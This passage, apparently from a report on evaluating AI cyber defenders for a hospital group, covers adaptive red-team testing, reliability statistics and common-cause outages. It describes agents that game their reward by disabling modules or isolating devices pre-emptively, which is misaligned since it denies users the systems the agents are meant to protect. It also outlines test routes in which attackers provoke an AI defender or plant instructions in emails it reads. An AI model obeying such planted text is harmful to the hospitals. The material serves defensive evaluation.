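The table is easy to fill in when each side has two options. But real defenders and attackers follow policies that specify an action at every step, and there are far too many policies to list. *CyGym* (2025) points out that even a single step can involve choosing among all subsets of the devices on a network. With 20 devices, there are more than a million subsets.

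The double-oracle procedure builds up a small table that contains the policies that matter. It starts with a few policies for each side, perhaps simple rules or random behaviour, and repeats three steps, which *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) sets out for network defence:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the current table, a pair of mixed strategies such that neither side can do better by changing its own.
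2. Compute each side's best response, the policy that does best against the other side's mixed strategy. This may be a policy that is not in the table yet.
3. Add any new best responses to the table and start again. Stop if there are none.

In the hospital example, suppose the table starts with one defence, sensitivity to programs, and one attack, ransomware. The defender stops 90% of attacks. The attacker's best response is to use stolen logins, which lowers the share stopped to 40%, so the procedure adds that attack to the table. The defender's best response to stolen logins is sensitivity to logins, so the procedure adds that too. The table is now complete, and its equilibrium is the mix that stops 65% of attacks. Neither side has a better response, so the procedure stops.

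If the best responses are exact, the procedure ends at an equilibrium of the full game. In a simulated network, computing an exact best response is usually intractable, so researchers train one by reinforcement learning, stop after a fixed amount of training and treat the result as approximately best. The procedure may then end even though a better attack exists, because training failed to find it.

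### What trained attackers did to published defenders

The most popular benchmark for such defenders is the second Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation challenge, or CAGE 2, according to *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025). It runs in CybORG, and a public leaderboard ranks defenders by how well they hold off the attacks in the scenario. Developers know these attacks in advance and can train against them.

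To check the ranking, a research team at the defence company BAE Systems held the CAGE 2 winner fixed and trained attackers to beat it, starting them on easier tasks and moving to harder ones. The winner proved "highly exploitable", according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025), which reports on a research programme for the UK's Ministry of Defence. The trained attackers were more dangerous to it than the scripted ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem elsewhere in the programme, where early defenders had become too closely fitted to hard-coded attackers.

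BAE Systems then used the double-oracle idea to train better defenders. In its *multiple-response* version, several learning methods can supply best responses, because a weakness that one method overlooks may be easy for another to find. The finished defender is a weighted group of policies, with the weights taken from the Nash equilibrium. Miles gives exploitability before and after this training, measured as the attacker's gain from switching to the tactics that the defender finds hardest:

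| Environment | How the attackers learned | Exploitability before | Exploitability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | Deep reinforcement learning | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | A genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines successful attackers | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

PrimAITE is a more detailed simulator that includes ordinary user activity. The two environments use different scoring scales, so only the change within each row is meaningful. The score fell by 81% in PrimAITE and 132% in CAGE 2.

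The poster presents the negative number as a sign that the attacker could not win, but it is also a sign that the search for a best response was incomplete. An attacker can always keep its present tactics, so a true best response can never do worse than those tactics, and true exploitability cannot fall below zero. The measured value of −12.50 means that training had produced an attacker weaker than the ones it started from. The new defender was clearly harder to beat than the old one, but a better-trained attacker might still have beaten it.

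Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, developed the method further. They present the multiple-response version as a framework for evaluating defenders as well as training them, so that an evaluator can compare several published approaches in one game. Their other contribution addresses the cost of training a new best response in every round. They use potential-based reward shaping, which adds

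γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward when the network moves from state s to state s′. Φ is a score that designers assign to each state, for example according to how many machines are still clean, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole run these additions cancel out, apart from the score of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The agent gets frequent hints during training, but the best policy stays the same.

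Frazer-Nash lists filling in the table as a second bottleneck, because each pairing of policies needs its own simulated runs. Ten policies on each side make 100 pairings, and adding one more to each side makes another 21. The plan for this phase was to discard policies that contribute little, and to test on CAGE 2 and CAGE 4. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) explains that in CAGE 4, five separate agents defend different segments of a network.

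The numbers matter less to the hospital group than the lesson that a defender can top the leaderboard against known attackers and still be a poor choice against new ones. The only way to find out is to train or hire an attacker. The trained defenders are also far from meeting a hospital's needs. Miles and colleagues acknowledge that, as of 2024, no defender in the British programme had successfully defended a network of more than about twenty machines.

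### Running an adaptive test

A result such as "the red team did not get in" means little unless readers know who was trying. Before the test, the evaluator writes down the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, and what will count as a failure. Each route needs its own entry, since a tester who is only trying to stay hidden will never discover that the AI defender can be provoked. The hospital group might run these tests on a copy of part of its network:

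| Route | Knowledge | Access | Budget | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding notice | A copy of the AI defender to practise on | One clerk's laptop | 80 hours and any AI tools on the market | The tester copies dummy patient records before containment |
| Provoking harm | The list of containment actions, but not of critical assets | One stolen staff password | 80 hours | The AI defender tries to isolate a critical asset, or cuts off more than 20 devices in an hour |
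| Planting instructions | Which language model the agent uses and which texts it reads | Email from outside | 5,000 messages | The agent closes a genuine alert or requests an action outside its task |

The first tester is deliberately told a lot about the AI defender, because if the defender is safe only while nobody knows how it works, one leaked manual or dishonest employee could make it unsafe. Meijer's attacker did serious damage without inside knowledge, so a second test with a less informed tester would show whether secrecy helps at all.

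The evaluator must also freeze the AI defender, as in the test for decline over time, before the testers adapt to it. The order is the same in live use. BAE Systems' work assumes that a defender often can't learn once it is deployed, while attackers can keep studying it. If the developers fix a weakness, the testers need a new budget to attack the repaired version, because replaying the old attack shows only that this one attack now fails.

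The main result is how much effort the testers needed to make the defender fail for the first time. Suppose five teams attack separately, four succeed after 6, 9, 15 and 40 hours, and the fifth gives up after 80. A success rate of four in five doesn't show how quickly the fastest team got in. The group should publish all five figures and pay most attention to the 6 hours, since a criminal who finds a way in can sell it to others.

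*Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) counts the steps before an attacker first does damage, using 50 simulated runs of 100 steps for each pairing of attacker and defender. It reports that, against a stealthy attacker, the best defender had a 95% probability of holding out for 18 steps, and two others for 13. This measure describes bad cases better than an average does, but with 50 runs it depends on the two or three fastest attacks. Steps in a simulator also have no fixed equivalent in hours.

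Human testers are still rare in this research. The British programme funded more than £20 million of work over four years. As it neared its end, Frazer-Nash described its first human red-team exercise against an AI defender as a five-day trial that was still to come. Testers now have cheaper help, because the frameworks that attackers have adopted began as red-team tools. A budget for testing hours should therefore state its date, since eighty hours of a tester's time with the AI tools of late 2026 may be worth several times as much as it was a year earlier. The group should also repeat the test when attackers' tools improve, even if the AI defender has not changed.

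### What no red team can rule out

A sceptic can object that these tests measure the testers' skill as much as the AI defender's. Any attack the testers find shows that the system is at least that weak, but if they find none, a better team might still succeed. The measured exploitability is therefore a lower bound on the true value. Testers who push the hospital's result from 85% down to 60% have proved a loss of at least 25 points, while the true loss in the example is 45.

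The objection is correct, and a larger budget does not remove it. It applies most strongly to planted instructions, because there are endless ways to phrase a sentence. The best reply is to restrict the AI defender's actions wherever the group can, rather than rely on the search for attacks. If the EDR refuses every request from the AI defender to isolate the login server, then provocation, planted text and honest error cannot get the server isolated by this route. Evaluators can check this refusal without imagining every possible attacker, because they have to examine one mechanism and every permission that might bypass it.

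Limits of this kind cap the harm the AI defender can do by acting, but not the harm from attacks it fails to stop, which they can even increase. If the group allows at most 20 isolations an hour, an intruder could provoke 20 on unimportant laptops and then launch ransomware from a twenty-first, which the AI defender would no longer be allowed to isolate. Allowing further isolations with an analyst's approval would help, though the intruder could then try to overwhelm or deceive the analyst.

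The group should therefore have its red team attack the limits as well as the model, and report the two results separately. For provoked and planted actions, it can aim to state firmly the worst the AI defender could do within its limits. For intruders who avoid notice, its only evidence is the testers' effort, and it needs other defences, such as backups and separate networks, that still work when the AI defender detects nothing.

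## Estimating failures that are rare and very costly

One mistaken isolation of the login server could cost the hospital group more than a year of mistakenly isolated laptops. The group therefore needs to know what confidence threshold the AI defender should meet before it acts on each device, and how often a disaster could happen. The threshold is simple to calculate once the group has estimated the cost of each mistake, but the frequency is much harder to establish because a disaster that happens once in ten years will probably not occur during any test.

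### How sure the AI defender has to be

The earlier rule for acting at once was p × L > (1 − p) × H. Write C for H, the cost of a mistaken action, and let L be the loss that a correct action averts, after subtracting the disruption that the action itself causes. The rule then favours acting when p, the probability of a real attack, is above the threshold

p* = C / (C + L).

With invented costs for two of the hospitals' devices, the thresholds are far apart:

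| Device | C | L | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | £200 | £20,000 | about 1% |
| Login server | £2 million | £3 million | 40% |

For the server, L assumes that a delay would let an attack do £5 million of damage and that isolating the server costs £2 million whether or not the attack is real. In the back-test, 9% of flagged alerts were attacks. For a typical alert with that probability, isolating the laptop saves about £1,600 on average, while isolating the server loses about £1.55 million.

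The thresholds only work if the AI defender's probabilities are *calibrated*, which means that about 40% of the alerts it rates at 40% turn out to be attacks. Many classifiers produce scores that look like probabilities but are not calibrated for the network they run on. Because attacks are so rare, developers may train a classifier on equal numbers of attack alerts and harmless ones. A score of 99% then means odds of 99 to 1 if half of all alerts are attacks. At the hospitals, harmless alerts outnumber attack alerts by 9,999 to 1, so the odds fall to 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. An AI defender that treated the 99% as the true probability would cut off every login in the hospitals, although a 1% probability barely justifies isolating a laptop.

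The group can check calibration by comparing the stated probabilities with what investigations found. This works for laptops, which produce plenty of alerts. It is harder for login servers, where a mistake does the most harm, because they produce few alerts. If the records contain only ten login-server alerts rated at about 40%, and four were attacks, the true probability for such alerts could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

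### What one disaster adds to the average

One £2 million failure in every 10,000 isolations adds £200 to the average cost of an isolation, as much as a mistaken laptop isolation costs. At 8,000 isolations a year, these failures would cost the group £1.6 million a year on average. If all 7,300 ordinary mistakes cost £200 each, they would cost £1.46 million in total.

A trial of 1,000 isolations has a 90% chance of including no such failure, and the group would then conclude that these failures add nothing to the cost. If one did occur, it would add £2,000 to the trial's average cost per isolation, ten times what such failures add over the long run. The average cost in a short trial is therefore a poor guide to a system whose worst mistakes are this expensive.

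### What a year without a disaster proves

Let q be the probability that one isolation causes a disaster, such as all the hospitals losing their logins. If the isolations are independent, the probability of n isolations without a disaster is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so

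q ≈ 3 / n.

Under the statistical rule of three, if no failures occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After a year of 8,000 isolations without a disaster, the bound is 3 in 8,000, so the record is still compatible with an average of three disasters a year. If the AI defender performed twice as many isolations without a disaster, the bound for each one would halve, but the yearly bound would still be three because there would be twice as many chances for a disaster.

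To show that disasters happen less than once in ten years, the group has to establish that q is below 1 in 80,000. That takes 240,000 isolations without a disaster, or 30 years, and nobody would keep the same model on the same network for that long. If one disaster happened during the test, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7 and the test would take 47 years.

Even these figures are too optimistic about servers, because most isolations involve laptops. If only eight of the 8,000 isolations involved servers and none of those caused a disaster, the chance that isolating a server causes one could still be as high as 31%.

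### Why more testing is not enough

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made a similar argument about software for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. They asked how long a program will keep working if it has run for a time t₀ without failing and nobody has any other reason to trust it. On their way of representing complete ignorance, the probability that it lasts a further time t is

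t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After one year without a failure at the hospitals, the chance of a second such year would be only 50%. Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer would need to see a billion hours without failure, more than 100,000 years, to expect even a 50% chance of another billion.

Readers can dispute how the formula represents ignorance, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that classical statistics gives results within a factor of about ten of the formula's. The hospital group's target of one disaster in ten years is some ten thousand times less demanding than the one for aircraft, but no test the group could finish would show that the target had been met.

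Finding and fixing faults during the test improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time between failures was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. Reliability had improved less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, so the count of isolations without a failure must restart after each repair.

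Another idea is to require two AI defenders from different suppliers to agree before a device is isolated. If each wrongly flags one harmless alert in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same alert one time in a million. But suppose that 1% of harmless alerts are hard to judge, that each system wrongly flags a tenth of those, independently of the other, and that neither makes mistakes on the rest. Each system still has an error rate of 1 in 1,000, but both now wrongly flag 1 harmless alert in 10,000, a hundred times as many as if their errors were independent across all alerts. The hospitals would have two mistaken isolations a day, compared with 20 a day using one system and one every 50 days if the errors were fully independent.

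Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that life-critical software would need an infeasible amount of testing, and that nobody could justify avoiding that testing by assuming that programs fail independently.

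A supplier with a thousand customers the size of the hospital group would have data on 240,000 isolations in 11 days. Large numbers of copies in use can demonstrate high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the supplier's other customers have different networks and critical assets. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) addresses this problem for self-driving vehicles that move to a new area, and gives the old evidence partial weight instead of accepting or discarding all of it. The hospital group would have to justify the weight it gave to other customers' isolations. At a weight of one tenth, 240,000 would count as 24,000 of its own, or three years without a failure.

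### Adding what the group already knows

Before testing begins, the developers may have analysed the code, and earlier versions may have a good record. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible value of q before the test. Few engineers could defend a prior in that much detail, but they may be able to defend a single statement, such as that they are 90% confident the AI defender has no fault that could cause the disaster in question.

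Conservative Bayesian inference needs only statements of this kind. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, it considers every prior that fits the stated beliefs and reports the least favourable result. Suppose the group's confidence that no such fault exists is θ, and it wants to show that q is no higher than q₀. In the least favourable prior, the remaining 1 − θ sits just above q₀, where the system misses the target but is least likely to fail during the test. After n isolations without a disaster, the group's confidence that q is at most q₀ is therefore at least

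θ / [θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)ⁿ].

With a target of one disaster in ten years, so that q₀ is 1 in 80,000, this gives:

| Confidence before the test | Confidence after one clean year | Clean years needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 29 |
| 80% | 81.6% | 16 |
| 90% | 90.9% | 7.5 |
| 94% | 94.5% | 2 |

The final confidence depends mostly on the starting figure, so that figure needs good evidence. A supplier's record justifies less confidence than people tend to think. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a supplier's last n products all met a standard and nothing else is known, the expected probability that the next one will is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, if the ninth product resembles the others. A rule outside the model can justify a much higher starting figure for avoiding a specific disaster if it blocks the action that would cause it.

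The method gives more encouraging results when it is used to estimate the chance that software will run without failure for some further period. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case value of this probability. If we apply their calculation to the simple belief used here, with 90% confidence beforehand, the chance that one clean year will be followed by another is at least 97%. With 50% confidence beforehand, it is at least 83%. A clean year is good evidence against faults that strike often, which are the ones most likely to strike next year. It barely changes the figures in the table because it provides little evidence against faults that strike once in eight years.

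The method is conservative about what the assessor left unstated, but it takes the stated belief as given. If the 90% figure is too optimistic, so is everything calculated from it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain part of such claims, because some uncertainty is inevitable (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011). The group should at least record who gave the figure and why, and show how the result changes if the figure is lower.

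### When one fault acts everywhere at once

All of these calculations assume that isolations fail independently. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. At the hospitals the correlation could be strong, because every isolation in a given month depends on the same model, EDR and list of critical assets. A fault in any of these could make many isolations fail together, and engineers call such a fault a common cause.

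Suppose the supplier updates the AI defender every three months, and each update has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a fault that will cut off devices in all the hospitals. The group can then expect such an outage about once in five years, but 81% of years will have none. A year without an outage tests only four updates, so it provides four trials, not 8,000. Four updates without a fault are compatible with up to a 53% chance that any one update is faulty.

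The harm from individual isolations does not simply add up. Isolating 200 laptops over ten days costs about £40,000 and causes some annoyance, but if the AI defender isolates 200 workstations in one hospital within a minute, the emergency department may have to turn patients away.

Ordinary security software has already caused outages like this. On 21 April 2010, McAfee released an update to its antivirus program that mistook svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, for a virus. Computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3 crashed or restarted over and over. According to Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout*, McAfee had not tested the update on that version of Windows with the affected version of the antivirus program.

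McAfee said its faulty update affected less than 1% of its business customers, but the harm to those customers was severe. *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System* (Reed, 2010) reported that about 8,000 of the health system's 25,000 computers went down, though a spokeswoman said enough others kept working to avoid compromising patient care. CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem* reported that about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients without traumas. The tool that companies used to distribute updates seems to have spread the faulty one faster. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* noted that the tool could not undo the damage because affected machines lost their network connection. Technicians had to go from computer to computer.

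The antivirus program took a mistaken action, as an AI defender does when it isolates a healthy machine, and repeated it on every machine with the same file. In a back-test on a million different files, the mistake would have counted as one false positive.

The outage of 19 July 2024 was much larger. CrowdStrike, which sells EDR software, sent its customers new rules for spotting attacks, and Windows computers that received them crashed. The company withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, but by then they had reached millions of machines. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rules, which could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event, and the software on the device, which supplied only 20. When a new rule referred to the 21st, the software read beyond the end of its data and crashed Windows.

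CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule, but every test had used a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st position, so the software never read that value. A separate checking program approved the new rules because it assumed that all 21 values would be present. The company released the rules to all customers at once. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company relied partly on four earlier releases of the same kind that had worked. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, four successes out of four give the next release a 5 in 6 chance of working. That estimate was too high, because none of the four had used the 21st value.

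*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on American hospitals by checking from outside whether their internet services still responded. Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had disruptions. Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most of the disruptions that were timed ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days. The researchers could not confirm with staff what happened on the wards, so the study measures lost services, not harm to patients. It is still better evidence for the hospital group of what a common-cause failure can do than anything in the group's own records.

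The faulty CrowdStrike rules were separate from the company's AI models, and the McAfee program was matching files against a list of known viruses. An outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, was closer to a failure of an AI defender. Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers can block requests based on the score. Cloudflare lists the features the model uses in a file, which it refreshes every few minutes and sends to its whole network. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The software normally used about 60 features and crashed when the file exceeded its limit of 200.

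Much of Cloudflare's core traffic failed for about three hours. Machines running an older version of the software kept working but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as a bot. Customers who blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors. The automated defence took mistaken actions on a large scale because the model had produced no proper scores, not because it had misjudged visitors. A back-test of the model would not have revealed the fault, which lay in the process that supplied its input.

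The evidence about a series of US outages in November 2026 is less clear. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked failures at several banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) to botched patches for flaws that AI had found (Forlini, *'A failure of implementation'*, 2026). Warner's own statement was preliminary and established no common cause, and the NSA blamed routine maintenance (IANS, *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*, 2026). Neither account describes an AI defender that acted alone. If the link to patches is real, people approved changes faster than they could test them. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, because attackers exploit known flaws so quickly. An AI defender that can install patches would operate under the same time pressure, and people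 would have less time to intervene.

### Testing dangerous situations more often

Developers of self-driving cars face the same arithmetic. *CUBICS* (2026) calls it impractical to demonstrate the rarity of catastrophic events by counting miles, and describes methods that let the failure rate vary with conditions. A tester can use this variation to save time by running dangerous situations far more often than they occur in practice, then correcting for their true frequency. If situation i makes up a share sᵢ of all isolations and leads to disaster with probability qᵢ, the overall probability is

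q = Σ sᵢ × qᵢ.

Suppose a disaster is possible only when the AI defender handles an alert on a server during maintenance, and that 1 isolation in 1,000 happens in this situation. To show that q is below 1 in 80,000, the group has to show that the chance of disaster in this situation is below 1 in 80. By the rule of three, that takes 240 tests without a disaster, instead of 240,000 ordinary isolations. Testers could run the 240 tests in a few weeks.

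The saving depends on knowing how common the dangerous situations are. If server maintenance really accounts for 1 isolation in 100, the same 240 clean tests are consistent with one disaster a year instead of one every ten years. The tests also have to differ from one another, because running the same maintenance script 240 times on the same server is closer to one test than to 240. An adaptive attacker invalidates the calculation by causing the dangerous situation on purpose.

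Oversampling cannot help with dangers that nobody has listed. McAfee's testers would have found their fault by testing one computer with the affected version of Windows, and CrowdStrike's testers would have found theirs by testing one rule that used the 21st value. Repeating their existing tests would not have revealed either fault. At the hospitals, an unlisted situation that makes up 1 in 10,000 isolations would arise about 0.8 times a year. If it always led to disaster, the group's disaster rate would be eight times its target, even after the system had passed all 240 tests.

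Near misses can reveal some of these gaps. If the AI defender asks to isolate a critical asset and an analyst refuses, nothing breaks, but the group learns of a situation to add to its tests. Near misses are also more common than disasters, so their frequency is easier to estimate. They give no warning of a fault like CrowdStrike's, where everything works until a release crashes the machines that install it. To look for such faults, testers have to try unusual inputs and faulty updates on machines that can crash without disrupting operations.

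## Testing in simulated and replica networks

The group can learn what happens when the AI defender isolates a login server only by letting it isolate one, and that cannot be the server the hospitals depend on. In a test network, the group can repeat this as often as it likes. Unlike in the back-test, the attack and the rest of the network also respond to what the AI defender does. The results are useful only to the extent that the test network resembles the hospitals' own.

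### From simulators to replicas

The test setting that needs the fewest resources is a simulator, a program that keeps a list of facts about each imaginary machine, such as whether an intruder controls it. If the defender isolates a laptop, the program changes an entry in the list. No real software runs, so the defender can practise on huge numbers of simulated attacks. An emulated network consists of virtual machines, which run real operating systems and programs on shared hardware. When the defender isolates a virtual machine, it breaks real connections, and programs that relied on them may hang or crash.

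A cyber range is a practice network, usually emulated, where people attack, defend and do ordinary work. A replica copies part of one organisation's network, including the commercial security products it uses.

| Setting | What it adds | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Enough runs to train a defender and try many network layouts | Any effect that its programmers did not write in |
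| Emulated network | Real software that can crash, hang or restart slowly | The organisation's security products, staff and habits |
| Cyber range | People who attack, defend and make mistakes under time pressure | Many repetitions, because people's time is expensive |
| Replica with commercial tools | The organisation's own EDR, settings and critical services | The full number of devices, real patients, and dependencies that nobody knows about |

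The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD), which included BAE Systems' work on trained attackers, developed several such settings. Hicks and colleagues describe four. Yawning Titan is an abstract simulator for testing ideas quickly, and PrimAITE is a more detailed one. Imaginary Yak runs real software on virtual machines, and PalisAIDE adds physical hardware. One aim was to train a defender in PrimAITE and have it work in PalisAIDE. This partly succeeded, but it took a lot of engineering.

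The hospital group could combine these settings by running thousands of attacks in a simulator, then repeating the few dozen runs with the worst outcomes in a replica to see whether the harm is real. It should also repeat a random sample of the runs that went well. If isolating a print server harms nobody in the simulator but stops the blood bank from printing labels in the replica, the simulator's other harmless results are doubtful too.

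### Two gaps between a test network and a real one

Hicks and colleagues divide the difference between test and reality into two parts. The *virtualisation gap* comes from imitating the network, its users and its attackers. The *modelling gap* comes from the defender's interface to that imitation, which determines what the defender observes, what it can do, how time passes and what it is rewarded for.

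Simulated users matter as much as simulated attackers. A defender trained without them may learn to stop attacks by blocking ordinary traffic. In a replica of the hospitals' network with no simulated nurses, isolating a nurse's workstation would appear harmless. Defenders trained against attackers that follow a fixed script can be exploited by trained attackers, as the CAGE 2 winner was. A defender may also learn to exploit quirks of the simulator, which makes it behave unpredictably on a real network.

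Some simulators give the defender a list of the machines an intruder controls. Workshop participants called this a "magic" observation, because no monitoring tool can reliably provide it. A defender that relies on it never has to handle false alarms, whereas 91% of the alerts the hospital group's system flags are harmless. Simulated actions can be unrealistic too. Isolating a laptop may always work at once in a simulator, but in a hospital the command may fail because the laptop has lost its wireless connection, and the AI defender has to notice the failure.

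Many simulators also make the attacker and defender take turns. If an intruder tries a new machine every ten seconds, and an agent built on a language model needs a minute to read the logs and decide, the intruder makes six moves before the agent makes one. In a turn-based simulator, each side makes the same number of moves. Hicks and colleagues advise developers to avoid turns where they can, and otherwise to check how much the results depend on turn-taking. They also question runs of fixed length, because some intruders wait for months before they attack.

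A defender's score can also be misleading. One example reward scheme deducts 2 points when an intruder takes over a machine and 1 point when the defender restores one, and adds 0.1 when the defender does nothing. The deduction for restoring a machine is the same whether it is a clerk's laptop or the login server.

In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues used rewards much closer to what people care about, but their agents still learned unwanted behaviour. In this ARCD project, they trained agents to protect a simulated convoy of military vehicles from false navigation messages. The agents earned 5 points for each vehicle that arrived on time with its cargo, 4 if it was late, 2 if it had lost the cargo and none if it never arrived. One of the first things all the agents learned was to block or disable electronic modules before any attack began. This kept the attack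 from working, and the agents lost no points for shutting the modules down. The team changed the training data and gave the agents more information, and plans to reward them for keeping systems available. A hospital's AI defender could stop attacks in the same way by isolating every laptop at the start of each day.

### Measuring whether the work gets done

Such a defender could get full marks in a test that consists only of attacks. QinetiQ, a defence company that evaluated ARCD defenders trained by other firms, therefore also measured what the defenders did to the network when nobody was attacking it. It first measured the network's performance with neither attack nor defence, then the damage from attacks and the defenders' ability to recover from them. It based its scores on "mission success criteria", which measure how far a defender lets the network's users achieve their objectives.

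QinetiQ tested several defenders in PrimAITE, then retested the best one in PalisAIDE. The comparison showed differences in how the two environments were set up, and suggested that more varied training would make defenders more robust. QinetiQ's account contains no scores, so it is more useful to the hospital group as a description of a method than as evidence that such defenders work.

The group could run the same comparison in its replica, with simulated staff ordering and reading blood tests. It would measure the share of results that reach the ward within an hour. These invented figures are averages over ten simulated days in each condition:

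| | AI defender off | AI defender on |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98% | 95% |
| Attack | 40% | 85% |

The baseline is 98%, so the group should not blame the AI defender for the 2% of results that are late anyway. During an attack the defender gains 45 percentage points, and on a quiet day it costs 3. If a is the share of days on which an attack would disrupt the hospitals, the average gain is

45a − 3(1 − a).

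This is positive when a is above 3/48, or about 6%, which is 23 days a year. A single ransomware attack can disrupt a hospital for that long, so the defender may well be worth having. Halving the harm it does on quiet days would lower the break-even point to about 12 days, but a test consisting only of attacks would not have detected that harm.

The average of 85% can also hide a serious failure. Suppose the AI defender scored 90% in nine of the ten runs but 40% in the other because it isolated the login server. If this failure occurs in one run in ten, a test of five runs has a 59% chance of missing it. The group should therefore report every run and investigate the worst ones. It should also reset the replica after each run.

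Hicks and colleagues add that researchers who train a defender by reinforcement learning should repeat the training with different random starting points, because a single run may do well by luck. Repeating the training shows how reliable the method is, but a hospital that buys a finished product needs repeated runs of that product. Hicks and colleagues also recommend recording which machines come under attack and where the defender acts most often, since average reward measures only how well the defender has learned to collect points.

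### What the ARCD defenders achieved

In an early ARCD test in PrimAITE, a defender trained by reinforcement learning faced an attack meant to disable a service. Its developers compared it with a defender that acted at random and a set of rules written with help from an expert with more than ten years' experience. The trained defender earned a higher average reward than the random defender in every case, but it outscored the rules in only about half. On that result alone, a hospital might prefer the rules because its staff can read them.

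However, the learned defender was easier to adapt. When the developers gave it more defensive actions, it soon performed almost perfectly, whereas rewriting the rules would have taken too much work even for this simple problem. It also handled an accidental network misconfiguration that the rules did not.

Another project simulated a ship's control systems for propulsion and chilled water. Teams of trained AI defenders found winning strategies more than 95% of the time even when they received only 75% of the alerts. They could also succeed when each defensive action had only a 50% chance of working.

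Losing a quarter of alerts at random is a fairly mild test. If an attack triggers ten alerts and each has an independent 25% chance of being lost, all ten will be lost about one time in a million. Real gaps in monitoring tend to hide whole attacks. At the Illinois supercomputing centre, 4 of 11 successful attacks set off no relevant network alert. A harder test would remove every alert that a particular technique triggers and add the false alarms that ARCD's researchers said future tests should include.

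ARCD also tried a defender on physical equipment, including sensors, a robot, laptops and servers. The defender faced a real attack and responded at machine speed, mostly with narrow blocks on connections from the attacking machines. Its choices were comparable to those of a human defender. The demonstration shows that a defender trained in simulation can act on real equipment, but it gives little evidence of how often the defender would make mistakes.

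### When the EDR defends the network too

In a replica with commercial tools, the EDR may act on its own, as it did when it stopped the attack tool Prinos and Brush were running. In the same laboratory network, they compared two defenders built on language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, a smaller model specialised in security. The defenders chose protective settings for Microsoft's EDR but did not isolate machines themselves. After each change, the attack tool attacked the network again. The four paired experiments included 20 attack runs in total.

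In the runs after the two defenders began choosing settings, 4,758 actions were blocked. Rules that the defenders had switched on blocked only 51 of these, about 1%. The EDR's automatic containment, which the defenders did not control, blocked the rest, so the total alone would overstate the defenders' contribution. The EDR's share ranged from 28.6% to 100%, depending on the experiment.

The EDR's behaviour also changed during the experiments. Between 18 and 20 May, the number of containment events in an attack run rose from 111 to 991, although the researchers had changed no settings and both runs took place before any defender had acted. During the first experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, containment events of the two main kinds fell by 686, and during the second they rose by 276. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the same defender look helpful in one experiment and harmful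 in the other, whether the reader took more containment events as a good sign or a bad one.

Even the 51 blocks are hard to interpret. The rule against password theft reacted mostly to ordinary Windows processes, not to the attack tool. The EDR also reports such events at most once an hour for each process, so the true number of blocks could be higher. Prinos and Brush recommend checking the EDR's records against the attacker's own.

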